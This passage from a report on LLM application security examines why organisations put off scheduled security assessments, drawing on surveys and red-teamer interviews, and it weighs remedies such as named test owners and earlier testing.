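| Write new code in languages that prevent memory errors | Strong | Such errors fell from 76% of Android platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
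| Search one's own code with LLM-based tools | Moderate | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes |
| Install updates by default | Moderate | Silent updates reached half of vulnerable machines in 27 days, against 41 for manual ones |
| Separate parts of a system to contain a break-in | Moderate | Reports of one kind of browser flaw fell from nine to two in six months |
| Give each user and program only the access it needs | Weak | Practitioners advise it, but nobody has measured the effect |

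The number of fixes shipped does not show how many flaws remain. No study behind these grades tested a defence against an attacker using a language model. A defence may also have a weak grade because measurements are missing, rather than because it fails.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful data would show how long misuse of an LLM application continues before it is discovered, who discovers it, and how much harm has occurred by then. A database of known incidents could not provide this, because it would omit the misuse that stays hidden longest. Suppose ten applications are misused. Six companies discover the misuse after five days, and in the other four it continues unnoticed for two years. The average is five days for the known cases but 295 days for all ten. In the earlier shop example, waiting for reports was cheaper than the best testing schedule only if they arrived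 within six months on average.

Companies could estimate how many cases of misuse remain hidden by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose a search of all the logs from one quarter finds 30 cases, and customers and researchers separately report 20, six of which the search also found. The search therefore found 30% of the reported cases. If it found the same share of all cases, there were about 100 in total, and both methods missed about 56. The true number would be higher if both methods tend to miss the subtlest attacks.

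Staged attacks would avoid some of this guesswork. A company could have testers steal invented customers' data 40 times over several months, without telling the staff who watch the logs, and record how many thefts the staff notice and how soon. Some of the thefts would need to be quiet, such as a single polite question about someone else's order.

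## Why organisations put off scheduled assessments

*NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) reports a survey of 1,080 professionals for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the past 12 months, 30% of organisations had carried out no cybersecurity assessment of any system, let alone an LLM application, even though the sample was mostly large organisations in critical sectors. Smaller organisations struggle more, and GIT Sicherheit (2025) reports that testing is a persistent challenge for 63% of small and medium-sized ones.

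The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) covers 2,112 UK businesses of all sizes. Only 13% had run a penetration test in the past year, and 18% had carried out a vulnerability audit. Among businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices to manage its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans. A rule about what staff may type into a chatbot would count as a practice, so the share that test their AI systems is probably below 24%.

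The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* gives a much higher figure. In its survey, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. That 64% is made up of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that assessed them only once. The survey's respondents include some of the world's largest employers, while most UK businesses are very small. The UK figure also includes businesses that are only considering AI and may have nothing to assess yet.

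These surveys show that organisations often don't test, but they don't separate those that postponed a test from those that never planned one, and none is specific to LLM applications. The reasons for postponing tests have to come from other evidence.

### Money, skills and ownership

Some organisations want to test but lack the money or the people. In the EU survey, 76% had difficulty attracting security staff, and 45% had trouble finding candidates with the required skills. Security staff made up 10.6% of IT staff, the lowest share the survey has recorded. Organisations are spending more of their security budgets on technology and outside services instead. That money can pay for a penetration test, but someone inside the organisation still has to give the testers access, read their report and arrange the fixes.

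Existing alerts may already fill the day of whoever would run the assessment. *What Is LLM Security?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that half of application-security teams spend at least 40% of their time sorting through findings from traditional tools. This figure deserves little weight, because the article gives no sample size and comes from StackHawk, which sells security testing.

If a team puts off a test because it lacks money or staff, it will run the test soon after getting them. If it then keeps finding reasons to wait, the delay has another cause.

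Organisations may put off a scheduled test because nobody is responsible for it. At the shop, the marketing team might write the system prompt, the developers maintain the order tool, the support team edit the help articles, and the purchasing department manage the contract with the model supplier. Each can assume that another will book the December test. Responsibility is often unclear at board level too. In the UK survey, only 31% of businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, although 68% of large businesses did.

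A simple way to check whether a test has an owner is to ask each team who would have to explain it if the test were missed. If the teams name different people, or no one, the test has no owner.

### Pressure to release

Testers can also lose out to people who want to launch a product. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. Ten worked at technology companies, including two at firms that test other companies' systems. Five were university researchers, and two worked on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

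Red teaming usually came late. Eleven participants said it started after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release. A serious finding that late means expensive changes and a delayed launch, so managers have a reason to hope the testers don't find one. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win.

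Another tester worked on weather-forecasting software. His team paused the sensors that supplied data to the AI system, and the defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's basic design. The team also got the software to produce fake reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought these might make good publicity, but later angrily ordered the testers to stop.

Red teams also had little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another project the whole red team was four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues add that companies trying to catch up with market leaders tend to use their scarce computing power to improve their models instead of testing them. Most companies also offered no formal psychological support to people who had to review violent or pornographic output, and some men who found the work distressing left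 or moved to other tasks.

Seventeen interviews can show how these pressures work, but not how common they are. Ren and colleagues recruited partly through participants' contacts, who may have had similar experiences. All the participants worked in one country and in or around red teaming, so the study can't explain why other organisations never test. It also mostly concerns tests before release, many of which were for offensive content rather than ways to break in. A yearly test of a live product may meet less resistance because no launch depends on it, or more resistance because repairs would disrupt customers.

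Software teams were already leaving security work until late in development before LLM applications. For *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle*, Assal and Chiasson (2018) interviewed 13 developers about 15 teams, each at a different North American company. They assessed how much each team considered security at each of six development stages. Six teams considered it at most stages, while the other nine barely considered it or ignored it. Seven of the nine ignored security when developers tested their own code, but seven of the nine gave it at least some attention in testing after development.

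Company size did not seem to explain the difference between the two groups, since the team from the smallest company in the study did much better than one from a far larger company. Assal and Chiasson point instead to company culture, security knowledge, outside pressure, past incidents and how teams divide their work. To follow recommended practice, some teams would have had to reassign tasks, which they typically considered unreasonable. This sample is small too, and each team's practices come from one developer's account.

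Together, the two studies make it plausible that release pressure delays testing in many kinds of company. For example, if development overruns by two weeks and the launch date stays the same, the company takes those two weeks from testing.

### Reliance on the model supplier

A company may also put off testing because it believes its supplier has already done it. In the UK survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. Only 15% had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. One medium-sized business adopted a new customer database even though it had noticed that the database didn't support multi-factor authentication.

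Trusting an established supplier is partly sensible, but its tests of the model can't reveal the missing ownership check in the shop's own order tool. A company that mistakes those tests for its own will send the supplier's safety report when asked for its latest test results.

### No agreed pass mark

Managers may also hesitate to pay for a test when nobody can tell them what counts as passing. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that testing cannot guarantee that a language model is safe. They compare the problem with testing conventional software, where the number of possible routes through a program grows exponentially, so that 20 independent yes-or-no decisions produce more than a million routes. Testers can try only some of these and must judge the rest by assuming how errors are distributed. Testers of a language model have the same problem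 because they see only a small sample of its possible replies.

Spelda and Stritecky point out that red teaming is not well defined, since the term covers any procedure that might uncover harmful behaviour. When Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom they were trying to protect, the answers included teenagers, people who are easily misled, and customers of one shopping platform.

A test with a clear pass mark can also be too narrow. One expert whom Ren and colleagues interviewed tested a government chatbot against a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. The result is definite, but a chatbot could avoid every term on such a list and still reveal a stranger's address.

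The lack of a guarantee is a poor reason to wait, because a company can set its own limit, as the shop did for its release check. If this is delaying a test, people in planning meetings will keep going back over what it should cover, and nobody will be able to say what result would make the company switch off a feature.

### False confidence

Other organisations put off testing because they think they already do enough. In June 2026, Synack surveyed 97 security leaders and practitioners at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams keep finding critical flaws after scheduled testing ends*, 83% of the security leaders said their testing keeps up with changes to their systems. Synack sells continuous penetration testing, so it gains if readers lose confidence in scheduled tests.

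Other answers in Synack's *The State of Continuous Security Validation* (2026) seem to contradict this. In the past year, 95% of respondents had found high-risk or critical flaws outside their planned testing periods, and 42% did so at least once a month. Also, 38% said that at least a quarter of their critical attack surface (the important parts of their systems that an attacker could reach) had gone untested for 90 days.

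If the same people answered both questions, at least 78% believed their testing was keeping up even though they had found serious flaws between tests. Synack treats this as misplaced confidence, and for some respondents it probably is. But a company with good monitoring, release checks and a bounty programme would also find many flaws between scheduled tests, and would have good reason to be confident. The 95% figure doesn't distinguish such companies from those that found their flaws by luck.

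The 38% figure doesn't show that anyone missed a test either. If a company tests each system once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year, about three-quarters of its systems will at any time have gone more than 90 days without a test. The sample is also so small that, even if Synack had chosen its respondents at random, the true share could easily be anywhere between 28% and 48%.

Synack also asked what stood in the way of continuous validation, meaning frequent checks of whether attackers could exploit a flaw. Respondents named compliance cycles, difficulty integrating the tools, distrust of automated findings, false alarms, difficulty proving a return on investment, and unclear ownership. Several of these barriers could plausibly delay scheduled tests too, but Synack didn't ask about that. Compliance cycles are an exception because they usually require scheduled tests, so they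 are an obstacle only to replacing them. The survey also covered security testing in general, not testing of LLM applications specifically.

The shop's managers may still be falsely confident. They might know that testers examined the website last December, but not that the testers never tried the chatbot. Managers who can give the date of the last test but can't say what it covered may be making this mistake.

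### A benefit that nobody sees

When a test prevents an attack, the manager who paid for it can show what it cost but not the loss it prevented. If a yearly test costs an organisation $30,000 and removes a 1-in-20 chance each year of losing $1 million, it prevents an average loss of $50,000 a year. But a manager who skips it for five years has a 77% chance of seeing no such loss, in which case they will appear to have saved $150,000.

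Companies' experience can make the danger look small. In the UK survey, the typical business that had suffered a breach or attack said the most disruptive one had cost it nothing, and only 5% of these businesses reported a cost above £4,000. The businesses estimated these costs themselves, and only for attacks they knew about. For most of them, the most disruptive attack was phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent message to trick someone. A business that has dealt with many such messages has learned little about what a leak of its customer database would cost.

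Some companies tend to fund testing after an attack on them or a competitor, then stop funding it. In a UK survey, 61% of businesses that had a breach or attack took some action to prevent another.

### When waiting is reasonable

The economic models of waiting show that putting off a test can be the right decision. One small business told the UK researchers that its only AI was a very restricted website chatbot, which it compared to "talking to our website". If that chatbot can reach only public pages, a yearly penetration test could easily cost more than the attacks it would prevent.

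A reason for putting off a scheduled assessment can be sound at one company and an excuse at another, depending on whether anyone has checked it and who would be harmed if it turned out to be wrong.

| Reason for waiting | Reasonable if | Unreasonable if |
|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot can't do much harm." | Someone has recently checked its tools and permissions | It has gained new tools since anyone looked |
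| "We haven't fixed the last report yet." | Developers are making the repairs now, with a date for the next test | The company gave the same reason last year |
| "We would notice an attack." | Staff noticed most of a series of staged thefts | Nobody has tried to steal anything as a test |
| "A breach would cost us very little." | It would cost customers very little too | Customers would bear most of the harm |

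The second reason can justify waiting, but only while the organisation is fixing the flaws it already knows about. Companies leave many serious AI findings unresolved, and the shop would gain more by spending $30,000 on repairs than by paying a tester to find the same flaws again.

The last reason is the most troubling because the company's calculation may be correct. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company put shareholders first and aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, since it expected regulators to target the worst offender. Better information would not change this decision, because the company already understands the risk and has left its users to bear it.

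A company that decides to wait should write down its reason, the date when it will look again, and the changes that would prompt an earlier assessment. For the shop, these would include any new tool that can read customers' orders.

### Remedies

Each cause calls for a different response, and each response has a weakness:

| Cause | Remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and scarce skills | Set aside the money and book the tester at the start of the year | Managers can still cancel |
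| Unclear ownership | Name one person who must book the test or explain why not | The owner may lack the authority to insist |
| Pressure to release | Start testing during development, with testers who report to someone outside the product team | Early tests miss flaws that arrive later |
| Reliance on the supplier | Require the supplier to give notice of model changes | A small customer may be unable to negotiate this, and it doesn't cover the company's own tools |
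| No agreed pass mark | Decide before the test which results would require action | The company may set an easy limit |
| False confidence | List every part of the application with the date and type of its last test | The list shows what testers covered, not how well |
| Invisible benefit | Tell managers what data each repaired flaw had exposed | A test that finds nothing still looks like a waste |

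No known study has tested whether any of these remedies leads organisations to assess their LLM applications on time. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are cheaper and testers may seem less disruptive, but they base this on interviews and did not test it.

A company with many LLM applications could run its own trial by giving each of a randomly chosen half a named owner and a booked test date, then comparing how many tests in each half took place on time. If half of its tests normally happen on time, it would need about 36 applications in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 80%.

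A smaller test is often better than none. Suppose the shop can't afford its $30,000 test for another six months and has four open flaws, each doing an average of $60,000 of harm a year. A $3,000 test of the order tool alone might find only one of them. If the shop fixed that flaw at once, it would avoid $30,000 of harm during the wait, ten times the price of the test. Automated tests could be cheaper still, but 11 of the red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed did not rely on the available tools, though they hoped for more automation. Some called the tools inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

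Regulation evidently drives security spending without ensuring that every organisation tests. In the EU survey, 70% of organisations named regulatory compliance as the main driver of their security spending, yet 30% had carried out no assessment in a year. Advice has a weaker effect. Among UK businesses that had seen government guidance on cyber security, 38% said they had changed something as a result, and 46% had done nothing.

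Customers can apply pressure too. The share of large UK businesses that require their suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year. Over the same period, the share of small businesses with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate, rose from 5% to 12%. One small business said it was looking into the certificate purely because clients were asking for it. Customers' demands are a plausible reason for the increase, though the survey doesn't show that they caused it. Cyber Essentials covers only basic controls, such as firewalls and software updates, so the shop could earn the certificate without testing whether its chatbot would reveal another customer's order.
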